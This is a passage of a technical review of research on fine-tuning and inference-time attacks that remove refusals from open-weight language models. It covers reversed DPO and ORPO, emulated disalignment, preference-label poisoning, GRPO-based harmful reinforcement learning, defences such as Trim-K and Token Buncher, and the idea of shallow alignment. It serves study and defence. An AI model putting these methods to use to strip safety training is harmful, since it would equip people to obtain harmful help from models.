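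*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on four later open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers trained the models on 390 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They then tested the models on 1,900 other questions, and three language models voted on each answer. They tried DPO, four supervised methods and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO adds the standard supervised loss on the preferred answer to a term that compares the odds of the two answers, and it uses no reference model.

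ORPO was the most effective attack, and the only one that worked on Google's Gemma 2. DPO's own result is unclear. The main comparison puts it in a second tier together with supervised training through LoRA, but the discussion of dataset size calls it largely ineffective with any number of examples. Supervised LoRA training needed the least data, and 13 examples were enough for every model except Gemma 2. It also cost the most general ability: the average over four benchmarks fell from 74.7 to 68.5, compared with 73.6 after ORPO and 75.7 after DPO. (A method that barely changes the model will of course preserve its abilities.)

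Zhang and colleagues examined what the training had changed inside Gemma 2 by reading out the token each layer favoured as the model began to answer a harmful question. In the original model the later layers favoured apologies, and they still did after LoRA training. After reversed DPO they favoured hesitant words such as "not" and "sure", with no move towards a harmful answer. After ORPO the layers favoured harmful content. The demonstration rests on one question, but it is consistent with how the losses are defined. The DPO loss can fall just because refusals become less likely, whereas ORPO's supervised term also makes the harmful answer more likely, token by token. ORPO's loss also depends on the current model's preferences rather than their change from a reference model, so a model that strongly prefers to refuse starts with a high loss, and training changes it strongly at first.

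When Zhang and colleagues used the same methods to repair attacked models, DPO generally restored the most safety, though the models lost some ability. They attribute the difference to the data. Attack datasets pair varied harmful answers with refusals that all sound alike, which gives a method a clear pattern to imitate or suppress. Ordinary safety datasets pair answers that differ in many ways, and a method that imitates the preferred ones may learn their wording more than their harmlessness. Swapping the labels exactly reverses the DPO formula, but the attacker's dataset still differs from the developer's in more than its labels.

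ORPO is not harmful in itself. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary tasks with unsafe answers marked as rejected, then attacked them with jailbreak prompts. After the largest training run on school mathematics problems, the ORPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the lowest attack success rate, 8.7%, while supervised training and DPO produced the steepest increases. On the other three datasets, however, the three methods' average rates were within about a percentage point of one another. The ORPO model also solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while another method solved 73.5% with a barely higher attack success rate.

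An attacker gains little by choosing reversed DPO over plain supervised training, and may end up with a model that is broken or still refuses. Preference pairs are more useful when the loss also includes a supervised term.

### Reversing alignment without training

The formula that recovers a reward from a trained model also allows an attack that changes no weights. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, apply it to pairs of published models, a base model π_base and its aligned version π_align. With β absorbed into the scale of the reward, the formula reads

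r(x, y) = log(π_align(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + log Z(x)

The reward is high for answers that alignment made more likely and low for answers that it made less likely. If the developer trained for safety, it should work as a safety reward, and an attacker could train the base model to minimise it. The attacker's objective is the average of −αr minus KL(π ‖ π_base), where the positive number α sets how hard to push. This is the same kind of problem as before with −αr as the reward, so its exact solution is already known:

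π_disaligned(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1+α) / π_align(y | x)^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and log Z(x) drops out because it is the same for every answer. The right-hand side contains only the two models' output probabilities, so no training is necessary.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, and the aligned model complies 2% of the time. With α = 1, complying gets a weight of 0.5²/0.02 = 12.5 and refusing gets 0.5²/0.98 ≈ 0.26, so the combined model complies 98% of the time. If the aligned model complied only 0.1% of the time, the combined model would comply 99.9% of the time. On this account, the better a developer's safety training works, the more harm an attacker can do by inverting it.

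The algebra holds for almost any two models, since any pair defines a reward of this form. Treating this reward as a measure of safety is an empirical assumption. Zhou and colleagues checked it on human-labelled answers to harmful questions, and safe answers tended to score higher than harmful ones in all the model families they tried.

The equivalence is exact for whole answers, but a program has to pick one token at a time. Zhou and colleagues therefore apply the formula to next-token probabilities, which only approximates the model that training would produce. The attack also requires both models' probabilities for every token in a shared vocabulary, which in practice limits it to open-weight models whose developers have also released the base version.

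The tests covered four such pairs and three collections of requests, each divided into safe and harmful requests, and two automatic judges scored the answers. Emulated disalignment had the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of the 48 combinations. The tests compared it with three other methods that need no training. For Llama 2, giving the base model a malicious instruction produced harmful answers at an average rate of 21.3%, and giving the aligned model one produced 2.1%. Contrasting the base model's output under a malicious instruction with its output under a benign one produced 28.0%. Emulated disalignment, which also gave the base model a malicious instruction, produced 37.0%. The contrast between two instructions thus accounts for nearly half of the gain over the base model with a malicious instruction alone, and the use of the aligned model accounts for the rest.

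These rates differ slightly from compliance rates because half of the requests were safe. For the safe requests in one collection, the share of Llama 2's answers that a judge marked as harmful rose from 8.0% with the malicious instruction alone to 22.7%. Harmful answers to innocent questions are of little use to someone who wants help with a particular harmful task.

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared emulated disalignment with the reversed training it imitates. They trained one base model towards safety with DPO at seven strengths, and away from it with reversed DPO at the same seven, then applied emulated disalignment to the safe models. At most strengths, emulated disalignment produced more harmful answers than reversed DPO, and the safer a model was, the more harmful it became when inverted. At the greatest strength, however, emulated disalignment gave short answers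 that did little harm, and reversed DPO was much more harmful. An approximation can beat direct training only if that training falls short of its own optimum, so the results at most strengths are another sign that reversed DPO often does. Contrastive weight edits, a related group of attacks, apply a similar subtraction to the weights instead of the output probabilities.

### When only some of the labels are wrong

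An attacker may be able to tamper with a developer's preference data without controlling the training. Such an attacker can flip only some of the labels, whereas reversed preference training flips all of them. In the budgeted label-flip model, the attacker picks at most K of the dataset's N pairs and swaps the preferred and rejected answers in each.

Flipping preferences at random weakens training more than it redirects it. If a fraction q of otherwise identical comparisons is flipped, the average DPO loss is lowest at the margin m where σ(βm) = 1 − q. For q = 30% and β = 0.1, that margin is about 8.5 in the developer's favour, and it favours the attacker only when q exceeds 50%. An attacker can do more damage with the same number of flips by choosing the pairs that most affect training.

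*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes a defence against such attackers. Its theory covers log-linear models, which describe each answer by a fixed list of features ψ(x, y) and learn only one weight per feature. Let v = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l) be the difference between the two answers' features in a pair. With z = βm, the gradient for that pair is β(σ(z) − 1)v. Swapping the answers reverses the signs of both v and z, which gives βσ(z)v. The flip therefore changes the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the current weights are.

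This lets the developer score each pair before training by how much damage flipping it could do. The score is β times the length of v, which is the same whether or not someone has already swapped the answers, so the developer doesn't need to know which labels are false. One version of the defence, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the highest scores. Another, Soft-Trim-K, keeps them but gives them less weight.

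For Trim-K, the gradient that the developer uses differs from the gradient on the full, untampered data by at most

B + Kδ / (N − K)

where B is the error that comes from deleting pairs even if every label is right, and δ is the highest score among the pairs that remain. With 30% of the pairs deleted, K/(N − K) is 0.43, so an attacker who flips as many of the remaining pairs can still shift the gradient by up to 43% of δ. Yang and colleagues turn this into a limit on how far the trained weights can end up from those that clean data would have given, however long the training lasts.

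The limit on the weights depends on several assumptions:

- The model is log-linear.
- Training uses the whole dataset at every step, with small enough steps, and stays within a bounded region around the reference model.
- The remaining pairs differ in enough ways to determine the weights being trained. If they barely do, the limit exists but is too loose to be useful.
- K is at least the true number of flips. A developer who guesses too low loses the guarantee, and one who guesses too high throws away good data.

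A language model whose internal weights are changing does not meet the first condition, because its features change too. Yang and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with small models of this kind.

Their main experiment used 160,000 preference pairs and flipped 48,000 of them. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each trained model's choices among candidate answers had drifted from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores, the drift was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the best case for the defence, since Trim-K deletes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped. When the attacker instead chose flips to steer the model towards a particular target, the drift was 0.130 with only a penalty for moving away from the reference model and 0.118 with both the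 penalty and Trim-K, so trimming reduced it by only 9%. With smaller attacks, the defence could reduce accuracy more than the flips did.

None of these tests measured refusals, so they don't show how well trimming would protect safety training in a large language model. The defence also depends on a developer who wants to remove the corrupted labels. An attacker who has downloaded the weights chooses all the labels and has no reason to trim any.

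## What does reinforcement learning add to the attack?

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both use answers prepared in advance. In harmful reinforcement learning, the model writes answers as it trains, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The attacker therefore needs harmful requests but no harmful answers. In the two studies that compared the methods directly, reinforcement learning removed more refusals than supervised training did, and it often damaged the model's other abilities less.

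### Sampling, scoring and updating

Reinforcement learning uses the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, with a reward for compliance. Unlike DPO, it samples answers from the model during training. In each round, the model writes several answers to a request, the scoring model gives each one a reward, and the trainer adjusts the weights.

The main studies of the attack all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced to train models in mathematics. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If K answers to the same request have rewards R_1 to R_K, the advantage of answer i is

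A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ

where R̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a harmful request four times, refuses three times and complies once, and the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each refusal has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58, and the compliant answer has one of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73.

Leaving aside the terms that keep the steps small, the trainer then moves the weights in the direction

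(1/K) Σ_i A_i ∇log π_θ(y_i | x)

Every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage, so one training step makes the whole compliant answer more likely and all three refusals less likely.

Four equal rewards give no signal, because every R_i − R̄ is zero. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) This is so whether all four answers refuse or all four comply. If rewards are 0 or 1 and each answer complies independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

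1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

The chance that four answers to a harmful request include both compliance and refusal, and so give the attack a difference to learn from, is about 4% when the model complies 1% of the time and 87.5% when it complies 50% of the time. The attack should therefore start slowly on a model that almost always refuses and speed up as refusals become rarer.

A graded reward makes the start of training easier. Dividing by the standard deviation σ removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. An answer that is only slightly less evasive than the rest is therefore reinforced as strongly as if it had complied fully.

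Sampling more answers per request also makes a mixed group more likely, and it helps most with models that refuse most firmly. In *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), sampling more answers raised the attack success rate from 84% to 94% on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that had resisted more than most. The rate hardly changed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it was already 97%.

### Requests and a scoring model, but no answers

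Reinforcement learning requires a model that scores answers, which is easier to find than the harmful answers needed for a supervised attack. To run a supervised attack for comparison, Liu and colleagues had to generate harmful answers with a larger model whose refusals had already been removed. Many published models, by contrast, can judge an answer. The three main studies used a small safety classifier, an open-weight general model and a commercial model. The choice of scoring model doesn't seem critical. When Liu and colleagues replaced theirs with another, the attack success rate fell only from 97% to 94%.

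The attacker may not need access to the model's weights. *Bait* (2026), which proposes a defence for companies that sell reinforcement learning as a service, reports a successful attack through one such service.

Training on the model's own outputs may also explain why it keeps its abilities. Supervised training has the strongest effect on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Some of those tokens express the compliance that the attacker wants, but others reflect the writer's style, phrasing and mistakes, which the model also learns. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has just written, so the wording is already likely, and training mainly changes how often it gives one kind of answer rather than another.

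Liu and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacked models and the original. After supervised training it was 0.18 on harmful requests and 0.13 on ordinary ones, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 after reinforcement learning. They had removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it can't explain the small drift after reinforcement learning. These figures are presumably averages per token, since a model that goes from complying 2% of the time to 97% must have a divergence of at least 3.7 over whole answers.

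If the model never writes a correct answer to a technical question, reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reward, and a scoring model that can't check the facts will reward answers that are fluent but wrong.

### One request and fifteen models

The smallest training set in this literature contains one request. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) attacked 15 open-weight models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion weights each. They trained every model twice, once on part of a standard collection of harmful requests and once on a single request. Microsoft (2026), the team's employer, describes the single request as relatively mild, with no mention of violence, illegal activity or explicit content. The scoring model scored answers higher when they carried out the request directly and in usable detail.

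The effect spread far beyond the subject of that request. Before the attack, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 13% of the requests in Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harm, and with none in 25 of the categories. After training on that single request, it complied with 93% overall and at least 60% in every category.

The average StrongREJECT score across the 15 models rose from 0.14 to 0.64 with the larger training set and to 0.59 with the single request. These increases are smaller than the Sorry-Bench result suggests, and they probably better reflect how useful the answers were.

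Russinovich and colleagues compared their attack with refusal ablation and TwinBreak, neither of which needs end-to-end training. TwinBreak finds the weights most involved in refusing and removes them. They scored each attack on each model by multiplying its success rate by the share of general ability the model kept. Their own attack had an average score of 81% with the larger training set and 79% with the single request, compared with 69% for refusal ablation and 58% for TwinBreak, which they could run on only ten of the models.

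Much of GRP-Obliteration's lead over refusal ablation comes from the Mistral models. The team downloaded ablated models that other people had published, and all four Mistral models were damaged. One of them solved 2% of school mathematics problems in a test, down from 85%. On the other 11 models, the average attack success rate was 84% for GRP-Obliteration with the larger training set and 82% for refusal ablation. A better ablation of the Mistral models might have closed most of the gap.

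The damaged models also expose a weakness in the scoring, because the classifier that judged three of the other tests evidently accepts some answers that are useless to an attacker. In those tests, 85% to 90% of the answers from the model that could no longer do mathematics counted as successes, but the same model's StrongREJECT score was about 0.01.

The models retained their capabilities well on average, but unevenly, especially after training on the single request. Qwen3-14B fell from 92% to 71% on school mathematics, and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 59% to 25% on a test of following instructions. With the larger training set, the same two models scored 91% and 55%. Training on one request is enough to remove most refusals, but training on more varied requests seems to better preserve the model's other capabilities.

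The training also lowered one model's ratings of how harmful requests were. Russinovich and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. Its average rating fell from 7.97 before the attack to 5.96 afterwards, and it rated 93 of the requests lower. The ratings alone don't show whether the attack altered an internal representation of harm that refusal depends on, or just made the model play down harm whenever someone asks about it.

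The researchers also attacked an image generator, using only requests for sexual images. The share of such requests that produced a harmful image rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. They suggest that a language model already has the knowledge to answer most harmful requests once it stops refusing, whereas an image generator may never have learned some of what it would have to draw.

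None of this shows whether reinforcement learning is a better attack than supervised fine-tuning, because the team didn't run a supervised attack.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised training as attacks on three open-weight models with three to eight billion weights. Both attacks used the same 4,000 harmful requests, but the supervised attack also used the ready-made answers that came with them. On the same two GPUs, reinforcement learning took 40 to 55 minutes and supervised training took 30 to 55, so the match in computation is close but slightly favours reinforcement learning.

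The result of a supervised attack depends heavily on the learning rate, so the table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at three learning rates. The last column is for WMDP-evil, a set of questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge, each reworded to have an openly malicious purpose.

| Attack | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT requests | School mathematics | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|
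| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, middle learning rate | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, high learning rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

Supervised training either left many refusals in place or ruined the model's mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning removed more refusals than any supervised run and left that ability intact. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern. The trade-off was milder for Ministral-8B, which kept most of its ability after supervised training at the low learning rate. It then gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, compared with 84% after reinforcement learning.

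Feng and colleagues report that, compared with supervised training, reinforcement learning gave a 25.2% smaller drop on general tasks and a 50.1% gain on WMDP-evil. Both figures match a comparison with supervised training at the middle learning rate. At that rate, the three models lost an average of 25.5% of their scores on two mathematics tests and a general exam, while reinforcement learning reduced those scores by only 0.4%. The 25.2% figure is the difference between these two losses, so reinforcement learning avoided nearly all of the damage, not just a quarter of it. With supervised training at the low learning rate, the difference is only about 3.5 points, but the supervised attack then leaves more refusals.

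The 50.1% average gain combines very unequal gains of 18% and 25% for the two Qwen models and 107% for Ministral. The unattacked models scored about 15%, presumably because they refused many of the questions. An attack can raise the score just by getting a model to use information it had already learned, so the gain doesn't mean that reinforcement learning taught the models anything hazardous. Supervised training also removed refusals but probably made the answers worse.

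HarmRLVR supports the first half of this result more firmly than the second. Liu and colleagues attacked five models with seven or eight billion weights, using 64 harmful requests from 16 categories, without answers. The name refers to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally means rewards that a program can check, but here the reward was another language model's opinion. They counted an attack as successful only if a judge gave the answer the worst of five grades. The average success rate on two sets of requests was 96.01%, compared with about 85% for supervised training on the same 64 requests with answers. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on only ten requests still gave a success rate of 89%.

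Reversed DPO reached only 42% on that model because the model tended to repeat the harmful request instead of answering it. This fits the earlier evidence that reversed DPO often breaks a model or leaves it refusing. The best of four jailbreaks reached 70%.

The effect on ability was mixed. Supervised training lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tests from 78% to 66%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 81%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 81% to 67% with supervised training and to 75% with reinforcement learning. The other three models had almost the same accuracy after either attack, with no real damage. The supervised attacks of 2023 also mostly preserved ability. Supervised training therefore risks damaging ability when the data or settings are poor, and a skilled attacker could probably avoid much of that damage.

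Both studies found that reinforcement learning removes more refusals than supervised training, but their scores may exaggerate the difference. Reinforcement learning trains a model to score well with one judge, and the tests then use another judge with similar criteria. In HarmRLVR, the scoring model and the final judge both used five grades of harmfulness. The supervised model was not trained on such grades, and Liu and colleagues report that it often attached disclaimers to harmful answers, which could keep it from the top grade without making the answers less useful. WMDP-evil is less open to this objection because it measures whether the answers are correct, and reinforcement learning scored higher there as well. OpenAI also chose reinforcement learning to test how harmful its gpt-oss models could become.

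Reasoning before answering gave some protection in a test on Qwen3-8B. The attack success rate was 92% with reasoning off and 70% with it on, although changing the reward then raised the rate with reasoning on to 84%.

Repairing the damage was harder than causing it. Liu and colleagues reversed the reward so that refusals scored highest, then trained the attacked Llama 3 model on the same 64 requests. Its attack success rate stayed at 96%, while its accuracy fell from 81% to 53%. The same repair worked on a model that originally had little safety training, cutting its attack success rate from 29% to less than 1%. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-driven damage to alignment is hard to reverse. But the repair may have failed for a simpler reason. If a model almost never refuses, most of the groups of responses used in GRPO contain no refusal to reward. Starting the repair with a few supervised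 examples of refusals might work better.

### Removing the variety that the attack needs

Reinforcement learning gets no training signal when every response earns the same reward, and Token Buncher, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, exploits this. Before releasing the model, the developer trains it to give nearly the same refusal each time it receives a harmful request, so the attacker's scoring model has no differences to reward.

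They measure variety by entropy. If the model gives token v the probability p(v), the entropy of its next token is

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero when one token is certain. With two possible tokens, it is about 0.69 if they are equally likely and about 0.10 if one has a probability of 98%. Feng and colleagues prove that the length of the gradient in reinforcement learning is at most C√H̄, where H̄ is the model's average entropy and C is a constant. Cutting the entropy by a factor of 100 therefore lowers this limit only by a factor of ten, so the defence has to make the model very nearly certain to keep the gradient small.

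The first attempt at a defense used gradient descent to lower the model's entropy on a set of harmful requests. After a reinforcement learning attack, the protected Qwen2.5-7B still answered 42% of the StrongREJECT requests harmfully, compared with 79% for the unprotected model. The low entropy had not carried over to all of the attacker's requests. A few answers still earned high rewards, and training amplified them.

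Token Buncher instead uses reinforcement learning itself to lower the entropy. The developer has the model answer 10,000 harmful requests and rewards it for certainty. Because the model generates the answers, the training also reaches unusual ones that a fixed dataset would miss. On 800 ordinary requests, the developer rewards the model for staying close to the original, which keeps the normal variety in its answers.

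A second part, the Token Noiser, changes how the model distributes the remaining probability. Suppose the model gives 99% to the first word of a refusal. Without the noiser, the words sharing the other 1% keep their old order, with compliant words near the top, and these become the most likely once an attack weakens the refusal. The noiser trains the model to spread that 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. An attack that pushes probability away from the refusal then mostly makes meaningless tokens more likely, and the model produces gibberish.

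Feng and colleagues attacked the three protected models with GRPO and three other reinforcement learning algorithms. They measured the harmful score, which is the share of answers that a classifier judged unsafe. They report that Token Buncher cut this score by an average of 52.4%, compared with 2.7% for RepNoise and 10.1% for CTRAP, two older defences designed against supervised attacks. The detailed results look stronger than this summary. Across all the models, all the algorithms and two sets of requests, the harmful score after an attack averaged 63% with no defence, 62% with RepNoise, 55% with CTRAP and 0.6% with Token Buncher. On WMDP-evil, the protected models scored between 3% and 11% after the attacks, lower than the original models scored before any attack.

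The defence reduced performance only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics fell from 89.4% to 87.6%, and its compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 98.4% to 96.0%. The smallest model could still learn new tasks, and it resisted reinforcement learning attacks afterwards.

A defence that works against a standard attack may fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind. Feng and colleagues tried several on Qwen2.5-7B:

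- They made the model's sampling more random, drew more answers per request and trained for up to 500 steps. The harmful score never rose above about 3%.
- They added a reward for high entropy, the exact opposite of the defence. The score stayed below 2%, since the extra randomness mostly brought out the noise.
- They used harmful requests unlike those in the defence's training data. Misspellings and slang made little difference, but requests wrapped in role-play and invented scenarios raised the score to about 14%. Adding some of these requests to the defence's training data brought it back below 1%, which helps only if the developer can guess what the attacker will use.
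- They ran a supervised attack first and reinforcement learning afterwards. This could restore harmful answers, but the model lost general ability as it did so. The loss was greater when they combined Token Buncher with SEAM, a defence that makes harmful supervised training damage the model.

The main gap in the low-entropy defence is that an attacker who has downloaded a protected model can switch to supervised training. Low entropy hinders reinforcement learning because that method can only reward answers the model actually gives, and the protected model almost always refuses. Supervised training supplies the answers itself, and its gradient is largest when the model is most certain of refusing. Feng and colleagues recommend adding a separate defence against supervised attacks, and they acknowledge that the existing ones are imperfect.

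Token Buncher's near-zero scores come from attacks that its own designers chose, and nobody else seems to have published a test of it yet. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, surveyed 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning and broke every one they tested, but their survey did not include Token Buncher and their attacks were supervised.

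## Why is safety training so easy to undo?

Meta used roughly 100,000 examples to train Llama 2 to be safe, and attackers undid most of that training with a hundred or fewer. An explanation must also account for why attacked models keep most of their knowledge, why they comply with harmful requests on subjects and in languages that the attack data did not cover, and why fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusal too.

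The amount of training data alone doesn't seem to explain why refusal in particular is so fragile. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a 2024 theory by Ji and colleagues that treats a model as elastic. Each dataset the model has learned from pulls it back with a force proportional to the size of the dataset and to how far the model has moved away from it. General training uses vastly more text than alignment does, so further training should move the model back towards its state before alignment, but attacked models don't return to that state. In tests by Yi and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 2 7B was still a far better assistant than the base version after harmful supervised training. The attack removed refusal but left most of what alignment had taught.

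### The first few tokens

Shallow alignment is the idea that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea and observed that refusals usually begin with the same few words. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

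They then made base models start their answers with such openings. Base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it answered freely, and to 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate for base Gemma fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. General training had already taught both models how a refusal continues, so a developer can make a model look safe just by making the opening likely.

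To see what developers' safety training changes, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models' predictions at every position in a set of harmful answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was far larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful text 42.1% of the time.

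Safety training probably changes only the opening of a response because the model rarely trains on responses that begin harmfully. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so the trainer rarely penalises the text that would follow one.

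Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. They prove that if the base model already gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε after the first few tokens of a refusal, the gradient of its predictions at those later positions is at most C√(2ε). Here C limits how fast the model's token scores can change with its weights. For ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.2C, so safety training would hardly change the predictions there. But in their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the limit is C, which is no real constraint, so the theorem doesn't cover these measurements, although they agree with the direction of the argument.

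The same arithmetic applies when an attacker trains the model to comply. Suppose the first token of a harmful training answer has a probability of 0.01 under the aligned model, and each later token has a probability of 0.5. The first token adds −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to the loss, and each later token adds −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability minus 1, which is −0.99 for the first token and −0.5 for each later one. The first token therefore contributes a larger gradient than any single later token.

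In a 100-token answer, the last 99 tokens account for about 94% of the total loss. But those tokens vary between answers, while compliant answers tend to open alike, so the gradients from the opening probably add up across examples while many of the others cancel. Changes to the opening also affect behaviour most. If the probability of a compliant first token rises from 0.01 to 0.95, the model goes from complying 1% of the time to 95%, even if nothing else in the answer changes.

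Qi and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The loss and gradient were much larger over the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Shallow alignment therefore explains the speed of the attack well. It may also explain why the damage spreads to other subjects, since refusals to help with fraud and with weapons begin with the same words.

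### A loss that protects the opening

If the damage happens mostly in the opening, then holding the opening still should prevent it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a different training loss. For a request x and a training answer y, it is

−Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ(β_t r_t)

r_t = log(π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t))

where π_aligned is a frozen copy of the aligned model, σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and r_t measures how much more likely training has made token t. The gradient at each position is the ordinary supervised gradient multiplied by the weight

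w_t = 2σ(−β_t r_t)

At the start, every r_t is zero and every weight is 1, so training begins as usual. As a token becomes more likely, its weight shrinks, and a larger β_t makes it shrink sooner. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.89 with β_t = 0.1, 0.48 with β_t = 0.5 and 0.02 with β_t = 2. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which leaves most of the answer almost free to change.

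The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task scores are on each task's usual scale, up to 100.

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
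| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On Gemma, the constraint cut the success rate of the attack using harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9%. The main drawback was in mathematics, where Llama started at 25.5 and improved by about a quarter less than it would have without the constraint. The constraint blocks much of the damage by covering only five positions, which is good evidence that the opening of a response matters. This defence is useful only to a company that runs the training itself.

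Shallowness is only part of the explanation. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that fine-tuning attacks also work when they aren't aimed at the first tokens. Qi and colleagues tried to deepen Llama-2-7B-Chat's alignment by training it on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Given five harmful tokens, the retrained model continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time, and it lost less of its safety than the original model when fine-tuned on harmless data. Harmful fine-tuning still undid its safety training, though in several cases less completely, which suggests that the shallow opening was not the only weakness.

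Alignment also does not have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to write an assessment of the request before it decides whether to answer. Training changed this model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. A broader version of the shallow-alignment idea is that later training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds evidence for this in selected models and settings, but no proof that such training affects only style.

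### The ability that stays behind

If attacks mainly release abilities that the model already has, safety training must have left those abilities in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for such abilities inside GPT-2 medium, an old OpenAI model with 355 million weights. They studied toxic language rather than refusal, and used DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text to make the model less toxic.

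A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state x, which every layer updates. Much of the updating comes from simple units called neurons. Neuron i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, and the neurons of a layer together add

Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

to the state, where f is close to zero unless its input is positive. In effect, a neuron writes its value vector into the state only when the state resembles its key.

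Some value vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's internal state, then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the one the classifier used. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed these vectors or any other weights. Tiny changes in many neurons added up to an offset that kept the internal state away from the toxic neurons' keys, making those neurons less active. When the researchers enlarged the keys of only seven toxic neurons, the score rose back to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

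Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Some shifts reduced activity that promoted toxicity, and others increased activity that opposed it. When the researchers copied the shifts of every group of neurons that lowered toxicity, they exceeded DPO's effect in two models and came close to it in the other two.

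The correction changes which neurons produce DPO's effect, but not the conclusion that DPO left the toxic ability in the network. That explains why attacks don't have to teach models the subjects they start answering questions about. It doesn't explain why the offset is so easy to lose, since many small changes could in principle be harder to reverse than one large one. GPT-2 medium was also never an assistant that refused requests, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy.

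### How a safe direction bends

Training on harmless data, such as school mathematics, often weakens safety too, which is harder to explain. A model with three billion weights can move in three billion independent directions. If safety depended strongly on only 1,000 of them, a random update would have, on average, one three-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so training on unrelated data should leave safety intact. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training can start in a safe direction and then curve into a dangerous one.

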